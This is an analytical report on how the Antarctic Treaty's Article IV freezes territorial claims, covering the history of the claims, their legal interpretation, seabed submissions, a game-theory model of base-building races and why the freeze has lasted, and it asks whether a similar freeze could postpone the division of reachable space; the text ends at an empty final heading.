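# The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims as a model for deferring claims to space

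## Unsettled claims in Antarctica and in space

Seven states claim parts of Antarctica, and many others reject those claims. The Antarctic Treaty, which twelve states signed in Washington on 1 December 1959, has frozen the dispute since it took effect in 1961. It neither accepts existing claims nor requires states to give them up, and nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can legally strengthen its claim. A 1991 protocol added a ban on mining. Some writers on humanity's long-term future argue, for their own reasons, that dividing up space beyond Earth should also wait. Whether the Antarctic Treaty could be a model for this depends first on what kind of dispute it dealt with.

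### How states acquire land, and why ice fits the rules badly

A state has title to land when it holds a right of sovereignty there that other states ought to respect. For land outside any state's rule, title traditionally began with discovery, when an explorer landed and took possession in his government's name. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) describes letters from 1924 in which the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, set out his government's understanding of the rule. Hughes wrote that claims in earlier centuries had rested on a discoverer's acts followed by occupation or settlement, sometimes long afterwards. Discovery without settlement gave no valid title, even if the discoverer had formally taken possession. He concluded that exploring a polar region could not make anyone its sovereign, because the climate ruled out settlement.

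Governments that wanted polar land preferred tests of sovereignty that they could meet. One was administration, in which a state shows its sovereignty by governing, for example by issuing licences and enforcing regulations, even where almost nobody lives.

Britain's claim rested on "innumerable acts of occupation and administration", particularly during the previous forty years, according to the introduction to *Antarctic Claims*, a set of diplomatic notes that the British Foreign Office released in February 1948. Some of these acts were minor. In 1934, for example, Muntean recounts that the British ambassador in Washington complained that an American expedition had run a post office with US stamps in the region that Britain and New Zealand claimed, and had never applied for a radio licence.

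Argentina came closer to real occupation. In February 1904 it took over a weather station on Laurie Island, in the South Orkneys, from a departing Scottish expedition, and it has staffed the station ever since. Wilson, in *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic*, considers this the strongest support for the Argentine claim. Chile held that it had inherited Spain's rights at independence, including rights to the land from the Strait of Magellan to the South Pole, which Charles V of Spain is said to have granted to one of his subjects in 1539. Most Antarctic claims are wedge-shaped because the claimants also borrowed the "sector" theory from the Arctic, where a Canadian senator had proposed that a country whose territory extends poleward owns everything up to the pole.

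The same evidence often supported rival claims. Wilson notes that a Chilean whaling company, the Sociedad Ballenera de Magallanes, took out a British whaling licence, which supported Britain's claim, while Chile cites the company's work in the South Shetlands in support of its own. Countries also disagreed about who first sighted the continent. The British credit Edward Bransfield, Americans generally credit Nathaniel Palmer, and the Soviet Union credited Fabian von Bellingshausen, all for voyages around 1820. R. N. Rudmose Brown, who had been with the Scottish party on Laurie Island, concluded in 1947 that no state could claim land it could not administer, and that this counted against every claim in Antarctica.

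### Seven claims and one gap

*Notes on Claims to the Antarctic Territories* (Headland, 2011) gives the legal instruments and limits of all seven claims. Britain made the New Zealand and Australian claims on behalf of those dominions.

| Claimant state | Date of claim | Longitudes | Width of sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1908, revised 1917 | 20°W to 80°W | 60° |
| New Zealand | 1923 | 160°E to 150°W | 50° |
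| France | 1924, limits fixed 1938 | 136°E to 142°E | 6° |
| Norway | 1931 (Peter I Island), 1939 (mainland) | 20°W to 45°E (mainland) | 65° |
| Australia | 1933 | 45°E to 160°E, less the French sector | 109° |
| Chile | 1940 | 53°W to 90°W | 37° |
| Argentina | 1943, extended 1947 | 25°W to 74°W | 49° |

The date of Argentina's claim is uncertain. The Norwegian Polar Institute's *Did you know that seven countries have claims in Antarctica?* (2011) dates it to 1942, but Wilson dates the first open counterclaim to 1925, when Argentina told Britain that its radio station on Laurie Island stood on Argentine territory. The claimants' motives also differed. Norway wanted to secure its whaling, according to the Institute, and it annexed its mainland sector in January 1939, in the same season that a German ship with two seaplanes surveyed that coast.

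Four of the seven claims do not overlap with any other, but those of Britain, Argentina and Chile do. The whole Argentine sector falls inside the British one, as do 27 of Chile's 37 degrees, and all three states claim the area between 53°W and 74°W. This area includes the Antarctic Peninsula, the warmest part of the continent and the easiest to reach. Argentina and Chile each sent naval expeditions into the British sector in the summers of 1946–47 and 1947–48. By November 1948 the three governments were exchanging drafts of a promise to keep warships out of waters south of 60°S for the coming season, according to a telegram from the US State Department (1948). Britain and Argentina still clashed at Hope Bay, on the peninsula, in 1952.

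No state claims the mainland between 90°W and 150°W. Wilson reports that the claimant states openly wished the United States would take this sector. It never did, partly because claiming only this sector would have looked like a surrender of American rights everywhere else. Officially, the United States made no claim, recognised none and reserved all rights. But Muntean describes two decades, ending in 1958, in which the government privately prepared for a possible claim. In November 1939, for example, President Roosevelt authorised members of an expedition under Richard Byrd to drop written claims from aircraft and leave them in cairns. Such acts gave the United States what the treaty would later call a "basis of claim", meaning past acts, such as discovery or occupation, that could support a claim the state has not made.

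The Soviet Union responded similarly. According to an account from the National Academies Press, in a note to Norway of 27 January 1939 it refused to recognise the Norwegian claim to Peter I Island and reserved its position on all lands that Russian navigators had discovered. It later added that it would not accept as legal any regime for Antarctica that other states settled without Soviet participation.

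### From shared rule to a standstill

The first American plan for ending the dispute was to pool the claims. In August 1948 the State Department proposed some form of international rule to the seven claimant states. *Eight Power Control Of Antarctica Proposed By America*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, lists all seven, which did not include the Soviet Union. The plan drew on the legal devices of trusteeship, in which states administer a territory under United Nations supervision, and condominium, in which several states hold sovereignty jointly.

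Chile refused. The American ambassador reported its reasons: Chile was certain of its rights, and no Chilean government could abandon them without a serious collision with public opinion (Bowers, 1948, *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State*). The Chileans also cited the Arctic archipelago of Spitsbergen as a condominium that had failed and ended with Norway in possession.

Chile already had an alternative to the American plan, which required claimants to hand over sovereignty. Julio Escudero Guzmán, a law professor who advised Chile's foreign ministry, had outlined it in July 1948 to Caspar Green, a visiting State Department official. The notes to a department memorandum, Hulley (1949), describe a joint declaration that would freeze existing rights and interests for five or ten years. During that time, new bases and expeditions would not strengthen a future claim, and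 governments could study a final settlement. Claimants would forgo only the advantage they might gain by building more bases, so a government could accept the plan without admitting any doubt about its title.

American officials slowly became more receptive to the idea. Hulley (1950), in *Memorandum by the Officer in Charge of British Commonwealth and Northern European*, called it "a most useful approach" and recommended giving Chile a revised draft, from which the Americans had removed the subject of whaling. No agreement followed, and seven years later Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat*, was still circulating studies of a condominium and a UN trusteeship.

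During the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a coordinated programme of research on the Earth, twelve states worked in Antarctica, including the Soviet Union. On 3 May 1958 President Eisenhower invited the other eleven to negotiate. His joint chiefs of staff objected to including the Soviets, but, as Muntean explains, they were already on the ice and would not leave just because they weren't invited. Paul Berkman, in a companion piece to Beck in *Fifty years on*, counts sixty secret meetings before the formal conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959.

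Goodwill among scientists helped, but Beck gives more weight to fear. Each Cold War bloc wanted to deny Antarctica to the other, and the rival claims threatened further incidents. He quotes John Heap, a veteran of the British Foreign Office's polar section, who thought the parties gained little from the treaty and signed because of what they stood to lose without it. *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), published in the United Nations Treaty Series, bears the signatures of the seven claimant states and of Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. Escudero was one of Chile's signatories. The treaty included his standstill but dropped the limit of five or ten years.

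### Reachable space

Reachable space is the part of the universe that craft leaving the Solar System could ever arrive at. It has an edge because cosmic expansion is accelerating. As Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, points out, the horizon that limits what people will ever observe also limits where they can go. Cosmologists work this out in comoving coordinates, a map that stretches with the universe, so that distant galaxies keep roughly fixed positions on it. As the map stretches, a craft at a given speed crosses less and less of it each year. Even for light, the total from today ($t_0$) into the endless future is finite:

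$$R_{\max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{c\,dt}{a(t)}$$

Here $c$ is the speed of light and $a(t)$ is the factor by which the universe has stretched. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the region inside this distance the affectable universe, and *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) adopts the term. A craft that maintains a fraction $v$ of light speed can eventually reach a distance of $vR_{\max}$. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so craft traveling at half the speed of light could reach only an eighth of the region.

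Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 10 billion, with around 100 billion stars each, or some $10^{21}$ stars in total. Uncrewed probes could make the journey and build industry, and copies of themselves, where they land. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* compares such a probe to an acorn, which turns soil and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. Forethought calculates that the minimum energy needed to send off 10 billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of light speed is less than a minute of the Sun's output. The probes would reach the nearest ten star systems in about a decade and most reachable galaxies within 30 billion years. These are estimates from physics; nobody has built such a craft, and the energy figure excludes the machinery needed to launch it and slow it down.

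Early launches could matter a great deal because of lock-in, a situation that is very hard to change later. Forethought suggests that a star system may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrived first could keep it indefinitely. Distant settlements may also be unable to report home, because their signals need time to cross the expanding gap. If the probes travel at a fraction $v$ of light speed, signals can return from a share $1/(1+v)^3$ of everything they finally reach. That share is half at 26% of light speed and about an eighth at 99%. The home galaxy could never learn that the other settlements existed, much less correct a mistake in them.

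Interest in delaying claims to space comes partly from the idea of a long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before taking steps it cannot undo. 80,000 Hours warns that agreeing on such a period could become much harder if separate groups rush to settle space first, but it also doubts that states and companies would accept serious delays.

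The timing of all this depends largely on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Forethought argued in March 2025 that AI able to replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which would make probes possible much sooner. It saw a serious chance of superintelligence within the coming decade. The forecast depends on recent growth in computing power and efficiency continuing until AI contributes as much research as people do. Forethought expects less dramatic progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as high-energy physics and drug development.

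Escudero's idea appealed to governments that already had claims and meant to keep them. No government has a claim to another star, and companies and AI developers, as well as states, might be able to send the first probes. Could an agreement still postpone the division of reachable space, as the treaty did for Antarctica?

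## What it means to freeze a claim

The Antarctic Treaty postpones the territorial dispute in a single article of fewer than 200 words, Article IV. The freeze consists of two limits, one on how anyone may interpret the treaty (paragraph 1) and one on what anyone may gain by acting in Antarctica while the treaty is in force (paragraph 2).

The negotiators often used the word "freeze", according to *Who Owns Antarctica?* (1994), a briefing from Durham University. New Zealand's foreign ministry objected to the word in 1984, writing that the treaty does not "freeze" or "set aside" sovereignty but protects the legal position of every party, according to Paterson's *Maritime Claims in Antarctica* (1997). Both descriptions fit, because New Zealand still has its claim and makes laws for its sector, but it can no longer strengthen the claim by doing so, and nobody else can weaken it.

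### What paragraph 1 preserves

The three clauses of paragraph 1 share opening words that rule out certain interpretations of anything in the treaty. This stops a state's rivals from using its signature on the treaty against it. Claimant states needed this protection because the treaty obliges them to tolerate things a sovereign would normally control, such as foreign inspectors and foreign expeditions that only have to give notice. Without paragraph 1, a rival could have argued that a government that accepted these things was no longer acting as a sovereign.

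Clause (a) covers the seven claimant states. By joining the treaty, they do not renounce any rights or claims that they had "previously asserted".

Clause (b) covers states with a basis of claim, chiefly the United States and the Soviet Union, which had announced no claims and so gained nothing from clause (a). Because a basis of claim could weaken without anybody giving it up, clause (b) rules out "diminution" as well as renunciation. It also covers the activities of a state's nationals, which helps countries whose sealers and whalers did much of the early exploring. The clause does not settle how good any of this evidence is. *Who Owns Antarctica?* raises the question, for instance, of how valid a claim form dropped from an aeroplane can be, and the United States could sign without answering it.

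Under clause (c), each party keeps its own position on whether to recognise other states' claims. A government that recognises none of them can therefore work inside the Australian sector for decades without conceding that the territory is Australian. The clause also preserves existing recognition, such as that between Britain and Australia, which recognise each other's claims, as Arpi and colleagues point out.

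Most signatories could rely on more than one clause. Britain needed clause (a) for its own claim and clause (c) for its refusal to accept Argentina's. The United States needed (b) and (c). Japan had only clause (c), because in its 1951 peace treaty it had effectively renounced any claim arising from its nationals' activities in Antarctica.

### What paragraph 2 forbids

Under the first sentence of paragraph 2, no act that takes place while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, or create any rights of sovereignty. When the treaty took effect in June 1961, Argentina had staffed its weather station on Laurie Island for 57 years. Those years keep whatever legal weight they had, but the 65 years since then add nothing to Argentina's claim.

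Article IV prevents activities under the treaty from being used to deny a claim, which matters as much as preventing their use to support one. Before the treaty, a claimant that ignored a foreign base risked having its silence treated as consent, which is one reason Britain complained about an American post office in 1934. Under Article IV, a claimant can close its own bases or ignore a rival's without weakening its claim.

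The second sentence bars any party from asserting a new claim, or enlarging an existing one, while the treaty is in force. No party, including the United States, can therefore claim the unclaimed sector.

The first of the two sentences makes certain acts legally worthless without prohibiting them, so a state may build as many bases as it likes, for any reason, without breaching Article IV. The second sentence prohibits only the announcement of a new or enlarged claim.

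The two rules also differ in how long they apply. The ban on new claims ends if the treaty ends. The rule about acts covers anything done while the treaty is in force, so on its wording those acts should still not support a claim afterwards. If the treaty ended tomorrow, the United States could announce a claim the next day, but the claim would have to rest on what Americans did before June 1961. Governments might not honour the rule about acts once the treaty had ended, and that possibility affects how they behave now.

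Padden (2022), in *Does Space Law Prevent Patterns of Antarctic Imperialism in Outer Space?*, notes doubts about whether Article IV prevents existing claims from expanding. The wording seems clear enough on land, but the doubt is more serious at sea, because international law has given coastal states much larger areas of seabed since 1961.

### How each side could say it had conceded nothing

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty does not address whether Antarctica has any sovereigns, so governments that disagreed on that question could each truthfully say that the treaty protected their position. A Chilean minister could tell his country's congress that Chile's claim was intact and that no British base could ever weaken it. An American official could tell the Senate that the United States had recognised nobody's claim and kept all its own rights. A Japanese official could report that his country's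 scientists would work wherever they liked on a continent that, in Japan's view, belonged to no one.

Some lawyers find Article IV unsatisfactory. Gillian Triggs, whom Paterson quotes, complained that it makes clear what it does not mean but never what it does mean. She called this a "purgatory of ambiguity", though she also credited it with letting the parties move on and set up a working system. Alfred van der Essen, who helped negotiate the treaty for Belgium, thought its "legal acrobatics" barely hid a contradiction.

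If an American stole something in the Australian sector, Australia would hold that its own law applied there, and the United States would deny that Australia had any authority over the thief. The parties to the treaty did not settle this disagreement in principle, but they did settle the cases most likely to come up. Under Article VIII of the treaty text in the United Nations Treaty Series, inspectors and scientists on exchange, along with their staff, answer only to the courts of their own country. For everybody else, such as a tourist, the states involved must consult each other to find a solution that both can accept.

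Later agreements reuse the technique. A 1980 convention on marine life in the Southern Ocean preserves any right or claim to "exercise coastal state jurisdiction" within the area it covers. That area includes the coast of the Antarctic mainland and islands farther north, such as Kerguelen, where other states generally accept French sovereignty. France can read the words as covering both its islands and the mainland sector it claims, while the United States can read them as covering only the islands. Lawyers call this way of drafting "constructive ambiguity" or the "bifocal approach" (Oude Elferink, 2009, *The Continental Shelf in the Polar Regions*).

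Still, claimant states gave up the chance to strengthen their titles by occupation, and the United States and the Soviet Union gave up the option of announcing claims for as long as the treaty lasts. As in Julio Escudero's 1948 plan, these were only possible future gains, and each side's rivals gave them up too.

### Freezes and their alternatives

People often use "freeze" loosely for any arrangement that calms a territorial dispute, but such arrangements differ in what they do to existing claims and in who controls the territory afterwards.

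| Arrangement | Existing claims | The territory |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Stand, neither accepted nor given up | States may use it but gain no title by doing so |
| Renunciation | End | Open to other claimants, unless another rule prevents it |
| Joint sovereignty | Merge into one shared title | The owners govern it together |
| International trusteeship | Give way to international supervision | Appointed states administer it and answer to the United Nations |
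| Common heritage | Have no force | States manage it for all humanity and share the benefits |
| Ban on appropriation | Have no force, and nobody may make new ones | States may use it but never own it |
| Dated moratorium | Stand | Some activity stops until a set date |

A state that renounces a claim gives it up permanently. If the Antarctic Treaty ended, Chile could resume its frozen claim as it stood in 1961, but Japan would have no claim to resume because it renounced any claim to Antarctica.

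Joint sovereignty and trusteeship, which American officials kept studying until 1957, require countries to agree on who is entitled to a share. Under joint sovereignty, Britain would have had to accept Argentina as a co-owner of land that Britain regarded as entirely its own. A freeze requires no such agreement, and unlike a court judgment, it doesn't produce a loser. Britain tried in the mid-1950s to take its dispute with Argentina and Chile to the International Court of Justice, but both countries refused.

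Common heritage became a serious rival to the freeze in the 1980s. Mahathir Mohamad, Malaysia's prime minister, argued in 1982 that uninhabited lands no more belong to their discoverers than colonies belong to colonial powers. Claimant states replied that they had acquired their titles under the law of the time, and that a later legal concept could not take them away. Padden also reports the criticism that Article IV rewarded colonialism by preserving the claims. This seems a fair description of the effect. A freeze preserves the existing distribution of claims, including those that began as imperial expansion, and a country that became independent after 1961 and joined the treaty cannot acquire a basis of claim. Yet the seven governments that held claims would not have signed a treaty that abolished them.

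A freeze postpones the decision on whether territorial claims are valid and leaves open the possibility that some are. A ban on appropriation, like the one in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, instead forbids states from ever taking the territory as their own.

A dated moratorium is closer to a freeze, and some writers use the two words interchangeably. But a moratorium stops an activity, such as building or mining, while a freeze lets the activity continue and removes the legal reward for it. A dated moratorium also has a time limit. Escudero's plan combined a standstill on rights with such a limit, which the treaty dropped without declaring the freeze permanent. According to *Who Owns Antarctica?*, Argentina and Chile refused to write an indefinite duration into the text because they feared that it would qualify their rights.

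### A base in someone else's sector

The American station at the South Pole lies across several claims, because the claimants' wedges meet there. The United States set it up for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. Under clause (b), that act can still form part of an American basis of claim, because it came before the treaty. Running the station since June 1961, when the treaty took effect, has added nothing to that basis. The same cut-off date applies to the stations the Soviet Union set up around the continent.

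A base founded after the treaty took effect in 1961 does nothing to support a territorial claim. By 1994, Brazil, Peru and Uruguay had all put on record that they had rights in the sector that Britain, Argentina and Chile dispute, and there was speculation that Brazil would make a formal claim. A Brazilian base in that sector would not support such a claim. Brazil would not need British permission to build it, and Britain would not need to protest to protect its own title.

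Article IV withholds title but does not affect physical possession. Brazil, for example, would still have its base, the harbour and the level ground, and anyone who wanted the same spot would have to look elsewhere. A freeze is therefore narrower than the word suggests, since states can go on occupying the territory while the question of ownership is on hold.

### A birth at Esperanza

On 7 January 1978 Emilio Palma became the first person known to have been born in Antarctica, at Argentina's Esperanza base in Hope Bay, where British and Argentine parties had clashed in 1952. His mother had travelled there when she was seven months pregnant. The magazine New Internationalist describes the birth as a deliberate move by Argentina's military government to reinforce its claim, in response to a visit by Chile's president, Augusto Pinochet, to an Antarctic base. Guinness World Records' *Most southerly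 birth* confirms that the Argentine government paid for the flight. Chile then did the same, and by 2009 the two countries accounted for eleven Antarctic births.

The birth cannot legally support Argentina's claim because it took place while the treaty was in force. The same applies to any later births under the treaty. The birth also did not raise the question of whose territory the child was born on, because children born in Antarctica take their parents' nationality, as ExplorersWeb's *Born in Antarctica* explains.

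Argentina did not breach Article IV, because it neither made a new claim nor enlarged its existing one. A state that already claims a sector may repeat that claim as often as it likes, including through symbolic acts.

The government may have had an audience at home in mind. It may also have been preparing for a day when the treaty no longer applied and a settled population could support its claim.

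### The seabed

The seabed is the hardest of these cases because the law changed after the freeze began. Under the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state has rights to the resources of its continental shelf, the seabed that extends from its land. Every coastal state's shelf extends at least 200 nautical miles, and farther, within certain limits, if the edge of the continent lies beyond that. To fix the outer line, a state must submit geological data to a body of experts, the Commission on the Limits of the Continental Shelf. A line the state draws based on the Commission's recommendations is final and binding.

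This put the claimant states in a difficult position. If Australia submitted data for the waters off its Antarctic sector, other states could accuse it of enlarging its claim. If it submitted nothing, it might fail in its duty as a coastal state and seem to admit that it had no Antarctic coast.

Whether a claim to the continental shelf enlarges Australia's Antarctic claim depends on what Australia originally claimed. Under Article 77 of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, a coastal state has rights to its shelf without having to proclaim them. On this view, the shelf comes with the land, so a state that measures it is claiming nothing new. Others argue that Article IV stops claimants from creating any maritime zone that did not exist when the Antarctic Treaty took effect in 1961. States had agreed on some shelf rights in 1958, but those rights probably did not extend to the outer edge of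 the continental margin.

Paterson concludes that Article IV can reasonably be read as either allowing or barring maritime claims. She thinks the law better supports the first reading, but expects each state to choose the one that suits its politics. Oude Elferink accepts that the wording of Article IV, taken alone, favours the claimant states, but finds their case weaker in light of how the parties have handled maritime zones in later agreements.

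The claimant states began to discuss the problem in Lima in 1999, occasionally consulting the United States and Russia. By the end of 2004 they had a compromise. Each could submit data and ask the Commission not to look at it, or submit nothing and reserve the right to submit data later.

Australia took the first option in November 2004. In its *Note from the Permanent Mission of Australia to the Secretary-General* (2004), it cited Article IV and asked the Commission to take no action "for the time being" on the shelf off Antarctica. Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States sent notes in response, most of them asking the Commission not to act on the Antarctic data, and the Commission complied.

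Norway submitted data in May 2009 with a similar request. Argentina had submitted its data a few weeks earlier without such a request, and Britain responded that it expected the Commission to take no action. In August 2009 Argentina told the Commission that it accepted this, and the Commission set aside the Antarctic part of Argentina's submission. France, New Zealand and Britain reserved their right to submit data later.

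This solution copies the structure of Article IV. The claimants recorded their positions, their opponents recorded their objections, and the Commission, the only body that could have turned the data into a binding line, did nothing. The Australian Naval Institute's *Has Australia's Antarctic Shelf claim been shelved forever?* calls Australia's submission a clever manoeuvre that avoided a direct challenge to the treaty. The solution worked because both sides wanted the Commission to stay out. Article IV would not have produced that result if a claimant had insisted on an answer.

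A related problem remains unresolved at Heard Island, which lies north of the treaty area. No treaty party disputes that Australia owns it, but the island's shelf runs south into the treaty area, where it overlaps with the shelf of Australia's Antarctic sector. A country can normally draw an internal line between two of its territories. Oude Elferink argues that Australia cannot draw one here that binds other states, because the treaty has suspended the question of who owns the land on the southern side.

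### Why a freeze can stop a race

By the 1940s, governments regarded a year-round base as essential to good legal title to Antarctic territory, so each had a reason to build one before its rivals did. During the Second World War, Britain sent Operation Tabarin to set up permanent stations in the sector it claimed. The expedition also removed other countries' markers, appointed magistrates and opened post offices.

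This example, invented for this report, shows how such a race harms everyone in it and what a freeze changes. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth V = 10. If only one builds a base, it wins the whole territory. If both build or neither does, they can expect to split it evenly. A base costs c = 3. Each cell below gives A's result and then B's.

| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
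| **A builds** | 2, 2 | 7, 0 |
| **A does not build** | 0, 7 | 5, 5 |

If B does not build, A gets 5 by holding back and 10 − 3 = 7 by building, so it should build. If B does build, A gets nothing by holding back and 5 − 3 = 2 by building, so it should still build. B can reason in the same way. Both states therefore build and end up with 2 each, although each would have had 5 if neither had built. Neither can do better by holding back alone, because it would then get nothing.

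Under a freeze, a state gains no title by building a base. Each state can expect half of the territory whatever happens, so a state that builds gets 5 − 3 = 2 and a state that does not gets 5. Neither therefore builds. The freeze does not decide who owns the territory, and neither state has to trust the other's good intentions as long as each believes that a base will not count toward title.

That belief may be wrong. Let p be the chance that the freeze collapses and that presence on the ground then counts after all. If that happens, a base is worth an extra V/2 to the state that has one. It raises that state's share from half to the whole if the rival has no base, and from nothing to half if the rival has one. The cost c is certain, but the gain comes only with probability p. Building therefore pays when

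$$p \cdot \frac{V}{2} > c, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{2c}{V} = \frac{2 \times 3}{10} = 0.6$$

With these numbers, neither state builds as long as both put p, the probability that the freeze fails, at 0.6 or less. The freeze can therefore work even if both think it will probably fail. If someone discovers a resource that doubles the territory's value to 20, building is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.3. Cheaper construction also lowers the threshold.

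A state benefits from building a base only if the freeze ends and governments then give credit for what states did while it lasted. If there is a 70% chance that the freeze ends, and then an 80% chance that governments give credit, the chance of both, p, is 0.56, and building is still not worthwhile. The wording of paragraph 2 matters because a rule that denies credit for acts during the treaty, even after the treaty ends, lowers p, provided that governments expect each other to respect the rule.

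The many Antarctic bases that states have built since 1961 are not proof that they expect the freeze to fail, because bases are also useful for research, and substantial research can earn a state a vote in Antarctic decisions. If these benefits are worth s, the net cost of a base is c − s, and the threshold falls to 2(c − s)/V, which is 0.4 when s = 1. If s is greater than c, a state will build even if it is sure that the freeze will last forever.

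Cheap gestures are the hardest to deter. Flying a pregnant woman to Esperanza cost far less than building a station. If a gesture costs 0.5 and would count for as much as a base, it is worth making once p exceeds 0.1. If it would count for only a fifth as much, the threshold rises to 0.5, which is still lower than the threshold for a base.

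## Why the freeze has lasted, and what it does not prevent

The freeze on Antarctic claims has been in force since June 1961. It has survived the end of the Cold War, a war between two claimant states over nearby islands, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine are both consultative parties, the treaty members that vote on Antarctic decisions. Writers on Antarctica explain the freeze's survival in four main ways: states no longer gained anything by pressing claims, the land was worth little, inspections made cheating visible, and every party feared what would follow if the treaty ended. Whether a similar freeze would last elsewhere depends on which explanation is right, because each relies on a condition that may not hold there.

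### What each explanation predicts

The Conversation describes Article IV as the treaty's most important provision, one that in effect seeks to neutralise territorial sovereignty. If peace has lasted because Article IV removes the reward for seizing land, states should see no point in fighting over Antarctic territory, even while they fight over something else. That peace would be in danger if governments began to doubt that the rule would hold.

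A simpler explanation is that the land has had little value. The Parliament of Australia (2021) notes that extreme weather and poor transport held back activity in Antarctica until the mid-twentieth century, and that hopes of finding resources there went unfulfilled. In 1983 Westermeyer quoted the judgment that oil or gas would be so expensive to produce there that companies would prefer other regions "for some time". On this view, states have given up little by holding back, and the freeze should fail once somebody finds something worth taking.

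The Arctic archipelago of Svalbard had a similar arrangement from 1872. People of any nationality could hunt, mine and build there, but no state could claim the land. *At the Brink of Doomsday* describes how this came under strain after prospectors found coal around 1900. Companies made conflicting property claims, and no institution could decide between them. The comparison only partly supports the low-value explanation, because the lack of such an institution also contributed to the strain.

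The inspection argument concerns military use. Article I bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Under Article VII, each consultative party may send observers into every station. Members must also give advance notice of their expeditions, their stations and any military personnel they bring to support research, according to the National Academies. These rules addressed a real worry, and Beck cites a June 1959 article in the American magazine *Missiles and Rockets* titled "Red threat from Antarctica". If inspection holds the system together, states can be expected to keep using it and to grow more suspicious wherever they cannot.

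However, inspection explains why Antarctica has stayed peaceful better than it explains why the freeze on claims has lasted. A state might hide a missile, but a territorial claim is useless unless other governments know about it, so inspectors are not needed to detect one.

The last explanation is that countries feared what would happen without a freeze. According to *Averting the Battle for Antarctica*, they were already tearing down each other's flags and destroying each other's stations in the years before the treaty. The United States expected a Soviet claim to start an expensive and dangerous race, in which the United Nations would probably have to intervene. Both the claimants and the superpowers would then have lost influence. O'Reilly (2017) gives more weight to the claimant states' worries about growing Soviet and American interest in the continent. If fear explains the freeze, members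 should unite when outsiders try to replace the treaty, and none of them should want to reopen it. The freeze would fail if a powerful member decided it could do better without it.

### The Falklands War

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and British forces retook them in June. The two governments also had overlapping claims in Antarctica, yet both stayed engaged in the treaty process throughout the war. The Lowy Institute (2026) calls this the most celebrated example of how members keep outside conflicts away from Antarctic business. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which regulates fishing under the 1980 convention on marine life, held its first meeting during the fighting, from 25 May to 11 June (CCAMLR, *Rapport de la premiere reunion de la Commission*, 1982).

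The lost-reward explanation passes this test. Britain could have seized an Argentine base on the peninsula, but under Article IV doing so would not have strengthened its legal claim. Fear of the alternative also passes, because a British or Argentine attack in Antarctica could have ended the treaty and reopened a dispute that involved Chile and both superpowers.

Antarctica's low economic value is a weaker explanation for why the freeze has lasted. Britain and Argentina went to war over the Falklands, which also had little economic value. The comparison isn't exact, because the Falklands, unlike Antarctica, had inhabitants. But it suggests that governments will fight over land of little economic value when sovereignty is at stake, and that low value alone cannot explain why they didn't fight over Antarctica.

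A second war has put more strain on the system. The marine commission met in Hobart in late 2022, eight months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and members spent much of the meeting making national statements about the war. But the Wilson Center found that the commission largely did its business as usual. The Lowy Institute sees some erosion since then, because members now criticise Russia openly in meetings where they used to avoid such matters.

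### Malaysia at the United Nations

Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad argued for common heritage at the UN General Assembly in 1982, and the Assembly took up the "Question of Antarctica" the following year. Mancilla recounts that Mahathir wanted the international community to run the continent instead of an exclusive group of countries. The claimant states would have lost their claims, and the United States, the Soviet Union and the other consultative parties their control over decisions.

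The members united, as the fear explanation predicts. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that they resisted any attempt to consider Antarctica at the United Nations. They argued that their claims, bases of claim and long record of running the continent gave them special rights and responsibilities. Interest at the UN also pushed them to finish the mining rules they were already negotiating.

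The treaty parties also brought critics into the treaty. India had raised Antarctica at the UN as early as 1956 because it was concerned that established powers would extract the continent's resources. It became a consultative party in 1983, and Padden writes that the invitation put pressure on India to drop its call to decolonise Antarctica. Malaysia softened its position more slowly. It moved from denouncing privilege to raising environmental concerns, began its own Antarctic research, and signed the treaty in 2011.

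The other explanations account for less of this episode. Article IV removes the reward for making a claim, but Malaysia wanted to abolish claims, not make one. Inspection had no bearing on the dispute. If the freeze depended on everyone thinking Antarctica worthless, the growing interest in its minerals should have divided the members, but it gave claimants and non-claimants a shared reason to keep others out.

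### The right to call a review

Since June 1991, thirty years after the treaty took effect, any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review how the treaty operates. In 1989, *Polar Prospects* described the date as probably less significant than some people suggested, but added that perceptions of it mattered. No party is known to have called a conference, and the official communiqué of the May 2026 consultative meeting mentions no request for one.

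Calling a conference would be easy, but its consequences would be hard to control. Under Article XII of the treaty, a majority at the conference could approve an amendment, but every consultative party would have to ratify it. If any had not done so within two years, any member could give notice to leave. A government that wanted a small change could therefore give every other member a chance to leave. This fits the fear explanation, since a member with little to lose would have less reason to avoid that risk.

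Inertia could also explain the lack of a review conference. The freeze has no end date, so nobody has to do anything to keep it going, and a member that would never have agreed to it in 2026 may still see no reason to challenge it. The lack of a conference therefore doesn't show that all 29 consultative parties actively support the freeze.

Together, the three tests favour the lost reward and fear of the alternative as explanations for why the freeze has lasted. The land's low value probably made both easier to sustain, and nobody yet knows how the freeze would hold up if Antarctic land became very profitable.

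### Dome A and the unclaimed sector

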